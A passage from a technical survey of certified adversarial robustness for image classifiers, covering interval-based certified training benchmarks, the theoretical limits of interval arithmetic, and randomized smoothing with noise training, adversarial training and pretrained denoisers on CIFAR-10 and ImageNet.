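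TAPS estimated the worst case more precisely than SABR on the small test network, but it certified fewer images than SABR at 2/255. Precision alone therefore does not determine how good a training loss is, just as tightness alone did not determine how good a relaxation was.

The next table compares the certified networks with networks of the same design trained in other ways. The attack-trained networks use EDAC, a refinement of adversarial training.

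| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, attack-trained | Empirical robust accuracy, attack-trained | Best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 89.18% | 72.42% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.95% | 42.48% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.79% | 33.16% | 27.73% |

The attack-trained networks keep far more clean accuracy but are nearly impossible to certify. CTBENCH estimates their certified accuracy at about zero, though this is based on only ten images per network, none of which the verifier could resolve in 1,000 seconds.

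Certified training trails attack training by much less on an easy task. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, TAPS certified 98.52% of the test images, while the attack-trained network withstood attacks on 98.95%.

Some researchers have used certified training to resist attacks rather than to obtain certificates. Adversarial training with single-step attacks takes little compute, though it can fail suddenly, leaving a network that withstands single-step attacks but has almost no resistance to PGD. De Palma and colleagues prevented this failure by adding an interval term. In some settings with shallower networks and longer training, pure IBP even beat ten-step PGD training at large radii on CIFAR-10. This fits CTBENCH's results at 8/255, where the SABR network withstood attacks on 36.11% of images, a PGD-trained network withstood them on 35.93%, and EDAC did clearly better than both.

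### Whole trade-off curves

Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. If methods are compared on a single pair of accuracies each, one may look better only because its developers chose a different balance. Kaulen and colleagues therefore mapped each method's Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where it can't raise one accuracy without lowering the other.

For each method and radius, they trained 300 networks. A search program used the results so far to choose the next settings, including the learning rate, the length of the warm-up, the radius used in training and the weight on the intervals. Fully verifying every network would have taken too long, so the search relied on fast incomplete verifiers. They then ran α,β-CROWN on only the most promising networks, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

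The search improved many older results, as these examples show. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Test set, radius and method | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
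| CIFAR-10, 8/255, IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

Better settings alone raised SABR's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet by almost eight points. Most of MTL-IBP's apparent lead over SABR on that dataset had come from tuning. At the two smaller radii, SABR and MTL-IBP provided all the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. SABR was generally better when clean accuracy mattered more, and MTL-IBP gave the highest certified accuracy.

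At a radius of 8/255, all four methods that Kaulen and colleagues compared, including plain IBP from 2018, supplied part of the best combined curve. They concluded that results at larger radii had improved only marginally since interval-based certified training began. They found that IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP performed almost equally well on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, and suggested that these methods had probably reached their limit on that test.

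The longer record supports this conclusion. At 8/255, certified accuracy rose from 32.0% in 2018 to 35.0% in 2021, and the best figure in CTBENCH is 35.41%. At 2/255, interval-based training of a single network improved from 50.0% in 2018 to 64.5% in 2026. But that is only about one point above the best 2018 result of any kind, the 63.6% certified by a cascade of networks that Wong, Schmidt and colleagues built.

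Even these figures are somewhat too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using results on the test pictures, which are meant to measure how a network does on pictures not used in its development. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, but they called the practice "clearly problematic" and measured its effect by repeating the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training pictures used to choose the settings. The trade-offs were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

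Verification also took a lot of computing time. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, α,β-CROWN needed an average of 47 seconds per picture, or about 131 hours for the 10,000 test pictures of one network. An IBP network took about 21 hours. Checking all the selected networks took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 hours for SABR on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. With a limit of 100 seconds per picture, these totals fell to 208 and 227 hours, and the trade-off curves hardly changed. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more pictures.

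### What intervals cannot represent

One possible reason for the plateau is that interval arithmetic cannot certify some simple classifications, however good the training. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a result of this kind for just three points on a line in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*.

Take the points −2, 0 and 2, and suppose that the outer two belong to one class and the middle one to another. A network can separate them by computing

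f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1,

which equals |x| − 1, and choosing the outer class when the result is positive. The middle point then keeps its label under any change smaller than 1. Intervals cannot prove this. If x lies between −a and a, each ReLU lies between 0 and a, so the interval bound on f(x) is 2a − 1. That is negative only when a is below 0.5. The proof covers half the true radius because interval arithmetic lets both ReLUs be large at once, which no value of x can cause.

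Replacing the 1 with 4/3 lets intervals certify all three points up to a radius of 2/3. But Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network, whatever its size or design, lets intervals certify every region a perfect classifier would handle correctly.

They proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced two units apart on a line, with alternating labels, where each point needs a certified radius of α. Intervals cannot certify any such network once there are 2/α + 5 points, rounding 2/α up to a whole number. For a radius of 0.5, that is nine points. Networks with one hidden layer can still classify all the points robustly, so the limit comes from the proof method.

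The published version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), proves more generally that no network can compute a non-invertible function with interval bounds that are exact everywhere. A function is non-invertible if two different inputs give the same output. The three-point classifier has to be non-invertible, because its output must fall from positive to negative and then rise again.

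Mirman and colleagues offered their results as an explanation for the field's lack of progress, but the results fit the evidence only loosely. The general theorem rules out perfect interval proofs, but it does not set a ceiling for CIFAR-10, at 36% or any other figure. Other researchers had already proved that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate a wide range of functions. The theorem also does not limit what a complete verifier can certify, yet the networks certified that way in CTBENCH did no better at 8/255.

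Tighter relaxations avoid this obstacle. In the same three-point network, the triangle relaxation limits ReLU(x) to at most (x + a)/2 and ReLU(−x) to at most (a − x)/2. Adding these cancels the x terms and gives a bound of a − 1 on f(x), which is exact. CTBENCH cites theoretical work from 2024 and 2025, by Baader and colleagues and by Mao, Zhang and Vechev, on the greater precision of tighter relaxations. Researchers have also tried to smooth the irregular losses that make such relaxations hard to train with, but as of 2025 intervals were still the most effective for training.

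### Explanations for the plateau

A weak verifier is unlikely to explain the plateau at 8/255. The MTL-IBP network in CTBENCH has a certified accuracy of 35.41%, and attacks fail on 36.02% of the pictures, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.61 points. Two branch-and-bound verifiers also disagreed on only nine of the 10,000 pictures at this radius, though this is weaker evidence because they work on similar principles. At 2/255, a better verifier could add more, up to 3.3 points for MTL-IBP.

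Poor tuning is hard to blame as well, after searches over 300 networks per method left certified accuracy at 8/255 where it was.

The evidence points more strongly to the training methods, all of which still rely on intervals. The newer methods improve on IBP by constraining the network less, but this stops working at large radii, where the less constrained networks are too hard to certify. The best settings therefore move back towards plain IBP as the radius grows. In CTBENCH, the best weight on the interval loss in MTL-IBP was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, and SABR's best box had 10% of the full width at 2/255 and 70% at 8/255. The certified CIFAR-10 networks also kept few neurons active at large radii, which leaves part of their capacity unused.

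At 8/255, EDAC trained a network of the same design against attacks, and the network withstood attacks on 42.48% of the images, seven percentage points more than the best certified accuracy. Stronger attacks might lower that figure, but if most of that accuracy is real, this design can represent a more robust classifier than certified training has found.

Researchers know less about the effect of other architectures. Kaulen and colleagues tried narrower, wider, shallower and deeper versions of the usual network, but only at 2/255 and with a shorter time limit for verification. The wide version did very well, but the standard network supplied more than half of SABR's best trade-offs. These are all variations on one simple design. Researchers also made progress with a different approach, building limits on change into the network itself.

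Some pictures may be intrinsically hard to certify. CTBENCH compared six certified networks at 8/255, each trained with a different method, and found 5,206 test pictures that none of them could certify. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been 766. All six certified the same 2,268 pictures, compared with an expected 18. Mao, Balauca and Vechev suggest that each picture may have an intrinsic difficulty, and that training might work better if it started with the easier ones. But the six methods all use intervals and the same network design, so a shared weakness would produce the same pattern.

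More training data might help, but both benchmarks used only the standard training images. One result suggests indirectly that data is not the main constraint at 8/255. A penalty on large weights, which counteracts overfitting, improved IBP at the smaller radii but lowered its certified accuracy at 8/255 from 35.28% to 34.36%. A network limited mainly by too little data would probably have benefited from the penalty.

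Larger training runs are also mostly untested. Training the MTL-IBP network at 8/255 took about six hours on a single graphics card from 2018. Kaulen and colleagues used far more computing power, but they spent it on trying many settings and on verification, and kept the networks small. The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 therefore show that better tuning does not end the plateau at 8/255, but not what a much larger network, trained for much longer on more images, would achieve.

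## Randomized smoothing and the first ImageNet certificates, 2018 to 2021

Relaxations and interval bounds track a change in the picture through every layer of a network, and usually get looser as the network gets deeper. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. A developer adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has an ordinary network label each copy, and outputs the label with the most votes. The certificate covers only this vote, which is a new classifier built around the network, and not the network itself.

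A vote over many noisy copies of a picture is harder to change than the network's answer on a single copy. The copies form a cloud around the picture, and an attack shifts the whole cloud. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the new cloud largely overlaps the old one, so the vote shares can't change much, no matter how erratic the network is at any single point.

### A first guarantee from data privacy

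Other researchers had already proposed such votes as a defence, but without a proof. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, derived one from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without revealing any person's record. It adds enough noise that changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. They treated the picture as the database and its pixel values as the records.

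Let s(x) be the score of some class, averaged over the noise. Differential privacy then guarantees, for any two pictures x and x′ that differ by no more than the attack limit, that

s(x) ≤ q·s(x′) + c,

where the factor q and the small allowance c depend on the amount of noise. If the top class has an average score of a, an attack can reduce it to no less than (a − c)/q. If a rival has an average score of b, an attack can raise it to no more than q·b + c. The top class stays ahead whenever

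a > q²·b + (1 + q)·c.

Lecuyer and colleagues built their networks with q = 2.72 and c = 0.05, so a must exceed 7.39b + 0.19. A picture with a = 0.9 passes this test if b is 0.05 but fails if b is 0.1. With the same noise, a smaller attack limit lowers q and c, so the picture with b = 0.1 can still get a certificate with a smaller radius.

For ImageNet, "Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy" put the noise in a small separate network that learns to reproduce its input, and placed it in front of Inception-v3, an existing classifier from Google. The combined network then needed only a short period of further training. A little noise reduced clean accuracy from 77.5% for Inception-v3 alone to 68.3%, and gave a certified accuracy of 59% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.09. A noisier version had a certified accuracy of 40% at a radius of 0.2. A radius of 0.09 covers a change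 of 23 grey levels to a single colour value of one pixel, or a change of a small fraction of a grey level to every value in the image.

Lecuyer and colleagues' certificates appeared eight months before Gowal and colleagues certified a network on shrunken ImageNet photographs. The two results are hard to compare because Gowal and colleagues used the ℓ∞ norm and their proofs involved no chance of error. Lecuyer and colleagues had only weak bounds for ℓ∞ and left better ones to future work.

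They also suggested that a working system could act only on certified predictions and refer the rest to a person. On CIFAR-10, one of their classifiers certified its predictions for more than 60% of the pictures at a radius of 0.05, and 93.9% of those predictions were correct.

### The smoothing theorem

Another group, led by Bai Li, used information theory to prove a larger radius later in 2018. Both guaranteed radii were smaller than they needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

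The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each value in the picture receives an independent random change drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let f be the original network, or "base classifier". The smoothed classifier g outputs the class that f is most likely to choose for a noisy copy of x. Suppose f chooses the top class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label for every change with an ℓ2 length below

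R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of such numbers fall below 1.28.

Suppose σ = 0.5, and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "panda" and 10% "gibbon". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. With the same percentages and noise, Lecuyer and colleagues' condition certifies a radius of only about 0.2.

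The radius grows with the noise and with the size of the majority. The formula does not depend on f's architecture or training.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof considers the worst possible base classifier. With two classes, the only known fact about f is that it labels at least 90% of the noisy copies of x "panda". If an attacker moves the picture to x′, the worst classifier is the one that is consistent with that fact and labels the fewest noisy copies of x′ "panda".

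Such a classifier would label as "panda" the points most likely to have come from the cloud around x rather than the cloud around x′, until they made up 90% of the cloud around x. For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, this likelihood depends only on how far a point lies along the line from x to x′. The worst classifier therefore divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to that line and labels everything on the side of x "panda". This argument uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

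Only the distance from x to the boundary matters now. For 90% of the cloud to be on the "panda" side, the boundary must lie 1.28σ from x, or 0.64 when σ = 0.5. If the attacker moves the picture 0.3 towards the boundary, the "panda" share falls to Φ(1.28 − 0.3/0.5), or about 75%. It reaches 50% when the picture has moved 0.64, which is the certified radius.

Salman, Yang and colleagues gave a shorter proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). They showed that if p is a class's vote share, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier. An attack can therefore lower the top class's value and raise the runner-up's no faster than this, so the two values cannot meet at a distance less than R.

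Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot certify a larger radius. For any change longer than R, some base classifier has exactly the observed vote shares, but its winning class loses the vote after the change. The certified radius can still be far smaller than the true radius for a particular classifier. For example, suppose the input is a single number, σ = 1, and the base classifier outputs "gibbon" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "panda" everywhere else. At 0, "panda" gets 54% of the votes, so the theorem certifies a radius of 0.1. But "panda" wins the vote at every point on the line, so the true radius is infinite.

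### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from random samples:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the picture and note which class wins.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From this count, calculate a lower limit for pA, using a method that sets the limit too high at most 0.1% of the time.
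4. If the limit is above one half, output the class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

The radius in step 4 comes from assuming the worst case, in which all the remaining votes go to a single other class, so that pB = 1 − pA. Cohen and colleagues found that this assumption was usually close to the truth.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower limit for pA is about 0.897. With σ = 0.5, this reduces the certified radius only from 0.64 to 0.63. The limited number of copies reduces the radius much more when the vote is almost unanimous. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for pA is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so no picture can get a radius larger than about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise this maximum only to about 4.3σ, and a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

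At this error rate, a non-robust picture has at most a 0.1% chance of getting a false certificate. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method without this uncertainty, argues that the risk makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, and that reducing it takes many more copies. The first objection is the stronger one, because no number of copies reduces the error rate to zero. But reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies lowers the ceiling only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it.

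Labeling a new picture without computing a radius also takes sampling, but much less of it. Cohen and colleagues count the votes of the noisy copies and test whether the winner's lead could be due to chance. At their usual error rate, the classifier gives an answer when 100 votes split 67 to 33 but abstains when they split 66 to 34. The table shows the results for an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25.

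| Noisy copies per picture | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

With 100 copies, each answer took 0.15 seconds, and most of the abstentions were on pictures that the classifier would otherwise have labelled wrongly.

An attacker may be able to make the classifier abstain often by moving a picture almost to the edge of the certified radius, where the vote can be close to a tie. The certificate limits the risk of a wrong label but does not guarantee an answer. To address this, Cohen and colleagues suggested certifying a smaller radius within which the winning label keeps a clear lead. The guarantee also depends on the noise being unpredictable. Lecuyer and colleagues warned that an attacker could improve the odds of success by submitting the same picture many times or by gaining control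 of the source of randomness.

### The ImageNet results

Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, as the base. They trained it on noisy pictures because a network that has seen only clean ones does badly on noisy ones. Lecuyer and colleagues had found that training without noise left certified accuracy near zero. At σ = 0.25, the noise typically changes each value by 64 grey levels. On a 224 by 224 picture, its ℓ2 length is about 97, almost 200 times a certified radius of 0.5.

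| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The paper's headline result is the 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. In the first two rows, certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero because of the sampling ceiling, which is a radius of about 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.50. A developer has to choose σ in advance, so no classifier achieves the best figure in every column.

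The figures come from 500 test pictures. Certifying each one took 110 seconds on one graphics card, so the full test set of 50,000 would have taken about 64 days. With 500 pictures, the 49% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The chance of false certificates has a smaller effect. Cohen and colleagues' correction for it lowers the 49% to about 48%.

Smoothing was a large step forward in network size, the first of the four tests. It worked on full-size photographs with an ordinary network of about 25 million parameters, though the radius was still small. In 2018, interval-based training had reached a certified accuracy of only 6.1% on much smaller photographs.

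Part of smoothing's advantage came from letting the network use all its capacity. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the dual-bound training of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, using the same small network for both. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest ℓ2 radii, and a larger base network improved its results at every radius. They attributed smoothing's advantage to the constraints of dual-bound training, which often reduces many of a network's weights to zero.

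*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still describes smoothing as scaling to larger datasets and models than verification, with better certified accuracy, and explores ways to compute the certificates less often. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast as standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method calculates the effect of the noise on a locally linear approximation of the network, so its guarantee depends on how well it accounts for the approximation error.

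### Training against attacks on the vote

Noisy training pictures teach the base classifier to cope with random changes, but not with an attacker who shifts the whole cloud. Salman and colleagues therefore combined smoothing with adversarial training. Their method, SmoothAdv, repeats three steps during training:

1. Search within the permitted ℓ2 ball for a picture that does the most damage to the smoothed classifier.
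2. Add random noise to that picture.
3. Train the base classifier to label the noisy result correctly.

To attack the smoothed classifier, Salman and colleagues averaged the base classifier's probability for the correct class over several noisy copies of a picture, then searched for the picture with the lowest average. Cohen and colleagues had earlier averaged the classifier's error on each copy instead, and found that attack ineffective.

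To see the difference, suppose the classifier gives the correct class probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 on two noisy copies of one altered picture, and 0.3 on both copies of another. The first picture has the larger average cross-entropy (1.97 compared with 1.20), because cross-entropy heavily penalises the 0.02. But the second is the better attack on the smoothed classifier, which depends on all the copies together, because its average probability is 0.3 compared with 0.5 for the first.

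To save computation, Salman and colleagues averaged over only one to eight noisy copies of each input during training. They tested the finished classifiers by attacking them with up to 128 copies, beyond which the attack hardly improved. They left Cohen and colleagues' certification method unchanged, so all the gains came from better base classifiers.

| Test set and ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy, Cohen and colleagues | Certified accuracy, SmoothAdv |
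|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 28% |
| ImageNet, 3.5 | 9% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

Each SmoothAdv figure comes from whichever of many networks did best at that radius, so the column again combines results from several classifiers. Salman and colleagues sometimes found slightly lower clean accuracy with SmoothAdv than with noise training alone. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier was noticeably less effective than SmoothAdv, because it does not prepare the network for the noise.

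Pre-training on ImageNet and then adding unlabelled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 81% at a radius of 0.25, but made almost no difference at radii of 1.0 and above.

Salman and colleagues also converted their results to the ℓ∞ norm. Changing each of n values by at most ε changes the input by at most ε·√n in the ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ2 radius of R certifies an ℓ∞ radius of R/√n. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. Their best classifier at that radius had 68.2% certified accuracy and 86.2% clean accuracy. The best interval-trained networks of 2026 reach about 64.5% certified accuracy at the same ℓ∞ radius. The comparison somewhat favours smoothing, because its guarantee is probabilistic and Salman and colleagues chose from all their networks, including those trained with extra data.

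At 8/255 the order reverses. SmoothAdv certified about a quarter of the images at the required ℓ2 radius of 1.74, while interval bound propagation had already certified 32% in 2018.

### Why other norms are harder

Dividing by √n is harmless for small pictures but severe for large ones, as the ℓ2 radius needed for each ℓ∞ limit shows:

| ℓ∞ limit | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ImageNet (150,528 values) |
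|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 1.7 | 12.2 |

On ImageNet, the headline ℓ2 radius of 0.5 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of only a third of a grey level. SmoothAdv certified 17% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 3.5, which converts to 2.3 grey levels, still below RobustBench's standard ℓ∞ limit of four. Certifying four grey levels with 100,000 samples would take σ of at least 1.6, even if the classifier gave every noisy sample the same label. Clean accuracy had already fallen to 44% at σ = 1.0.

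Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might provide guarantees for other norms. This worked for ℓ1, which limits the sum of all the changes. Researchers first used noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a bell curve. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) then developed a general theory of which noise suits which norm. Uniform noise gave a certified accuracy of 59.4% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 1, compared with 38.8% for the better of two Laplace methods, according to figures collected in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*.

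For ℓ∞, several groups found in 2020 that no choice of noise would help much. Their results cover the whole family of ℓp norms, defined as

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 2 this is the Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest single change counts for more, and ℓ∞ is the limit.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied a broad class of noise that affects each value independently. They proved that for p above 2, the largest ℓp radius it can certify shrinks at least as fast as

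1/n^(1/2 − 1/p).

For ℓ∞, the largest certifiable radius shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of input values. This is the same rate as in the simple conversion from ℓ2. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so with the same noise per value its largest ℓ∞ radius is about seven times smaller. Kumar and colleagues found that, in a family of bell-shaped distributions that includes the Gaussian, none improves on the Gaussian's radius by more than a constant factor. Yang and colleagues proved a limit with the same dependence on n for any method that uses only the vote shares. In Jamie Hayes's 2020 analysis, the certifiable ℓp radius also vanishes as p increases.

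Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, fixed the radius and asked how much noise it requires. For a guarantee to hold for every base classifier, the noise must hide the attacker's change from all of them. If some classifier could reliably tell noisy copies of x from noisy copies of x′, its vote would change.

An ℓ∞ attacker can change all n values in an image by ε, up or down, which produces a change of ℓ2 length ε·√n. Blum and colleagues showed that at least n/2 such changes lie at right angles to one another. To hide all of them, the noise must have an average square proportional to ε²·n along each of these directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, these squares add up to a total proportional to ε²·n², which is a variance proportional to ε²·n for each of the n values. The noise must therefore grow with the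 number of pixels, although each pixel's brightness stays within the same fixed range.

### What the limits leave open

These theorems describe how the radius shrinks or the noise grows with input dimension, but their constants can be too weak to rule out much at a given image size. For an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet, with the winning class ahead by 80 percentage points of the vote, Blum and colleagues' inequality requires root-mean-square noise of at least 0.24 per value, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Gaussian smoothing with the same lead would need σ of about 9.5. Blum and colleagues concluded from the growth rates that Gaussian smoothing is almost optimal, but in this example their inequality does not rule out a method that needs far less noise.

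A picture can also stay recognisable under more noise per value if it has more pixels. Cohen and colleagues considered a photograph with twice the width and height of another. A base classifier can average each square of four pixels, which halves the noise, and then apply the classifier for the smaller photograph. It can therefore tolerate twice the σ, which doubles the ℓ2 radius. Since √n has also doubled, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The noise grows as Blum and colleagues' theorem requires, but averaging the added pixels offsets the increase. This does not help with pictures that can be recognised only by their fine detail.

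The limits for p above 2 also do not affect the ℓ2 results. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a 2021 proof by Wu and colleagues of an upper limit on the ℓ2 radius with a factor of 1/√n, where n is the input dimension. But the limit is also proportional to the radius of a ball that holds most of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that radius is proportional to σ·√n, so the dependence on n cancels. The resulting limit of about 5σ is above the one that 100,000 samples already impose. The ℓ2 radius therefore shrinks as n grows only if σ has to shrink too.

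Blum and colleagues' result applies to guarantees that hold for every base classifier, and Yang and colleagues' result applies to methods that use only the vote shares. A certificate that uses more information about the particular classifier could be larger. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) suggests double sampling, which counts votes under a second kind of noise, as a possible way around these limits. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) argues theoretically for using several noise distributions.

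The classifier that outputs "gibbon" between −0.613 and 0.613 shows how a second count with a different σ can help. With σ = 1, "panda" gets 54% of the votes at 0, and the worst case consistent with that share is a boundary only 0.1 away with nothing but "gibbon" beyond it. With σ = 2, such a boundary would reduce the "panda" share to 52%, but the actual share rises to 76% because more of the noisy copies land outside the "gibbon" region. The second count therefore rules out the worst case behind the first certificate, though it requires sampling another set of noisy copies.

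## Pretrained denoisers and larger ImageNet certificates, 2020 to 2026

Smoothing needs a base classifier that can recognise noisy pictures. Early methods trained the classifier on noisy pictures, which took a lot of computation and lowered its accuracy. From 2020, researchers also tried removing the noise before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier. In 2022, using large pretrained models for both denoising and classification raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 57% to 71%.

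### Cleaning the picture first

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. For each vote, the system adds random noise to the picture, denoises it and classifies the result. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, so the proof stays the same.

Earlier defences had also tried to remove the attacker's changes from images, and stronger attacks broke them. This denoiser only has to remove the random noise that the defender added. If it removes that noise poorly, the votes split and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid.

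The simplest way to train a denoiser is to minimise the squared difference between the cleaned picture and the original. Salman and colleagues got better certificates by also training the denoiser to make the classifier give both pictures the same label, though this left strange artefacts in the cleaned pictures. This training requires access to the classifier's internals, so when they could only query the classifier, they trained the denoiser with other, public classifiers, and it still worked.

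| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, certified accuracy | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Denoiser, classifier available only for queries | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| Denoiser, full access to the classifier | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| Classifier trained on noisy pictures | 52% | 39% | 29% |

The denoiser made smoothing possible for ordinary classifiers, but it worked poorly compared with training the classifier on noise. Salman and colleagues also used it to certify predictions from four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing anything about their models. To save money, they sent each service only 100 noisy copies of each of 100 pictures. At σ = 0.25 and the usual error rate of 0.1%, the certified radius is only about 0.375 even when all 100 copies get the same label.

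### Borrowing a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. It creates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, usually over hundreds of steps. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser.

They first had to match two descriptions of noise. During training, a diffusion model sees a picture x at step t as

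x_t = √α_t·x + √(1 − α_t)·z,

where z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as t increases. Smoothing produces x + σ·z instead. Multiplying that by √α_t makes the picture part the same in both, and the noise part also matches if √α_t·σ = √(1 − α_t), or

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

The system finds the step t that satisfies this equation, multiplies the noisy picture by √α_t and runs the denoiser on the result. For example, σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes σ = 1 on the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1. The matching step has α_t = 0.5, so the multiplier is about 0.71.

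Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model only once per noisy copy. The full process adds fresh noise at every step, and the model then fills in sharp details that may belong to a different object. A single step produces a blurrier image, but classifiers label it more accurately. Using one step also avoids hundreds of passes through a large network.

The denoiser was a 552-million-parameter diffusion model from OpenAI, and the classifier was BEiT, a 305-million-parameter image transformer with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Carlini and colleagues trained neither model further. They ran the certification on 1,000 pictures, using 10,000 noisy copies of each.

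| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
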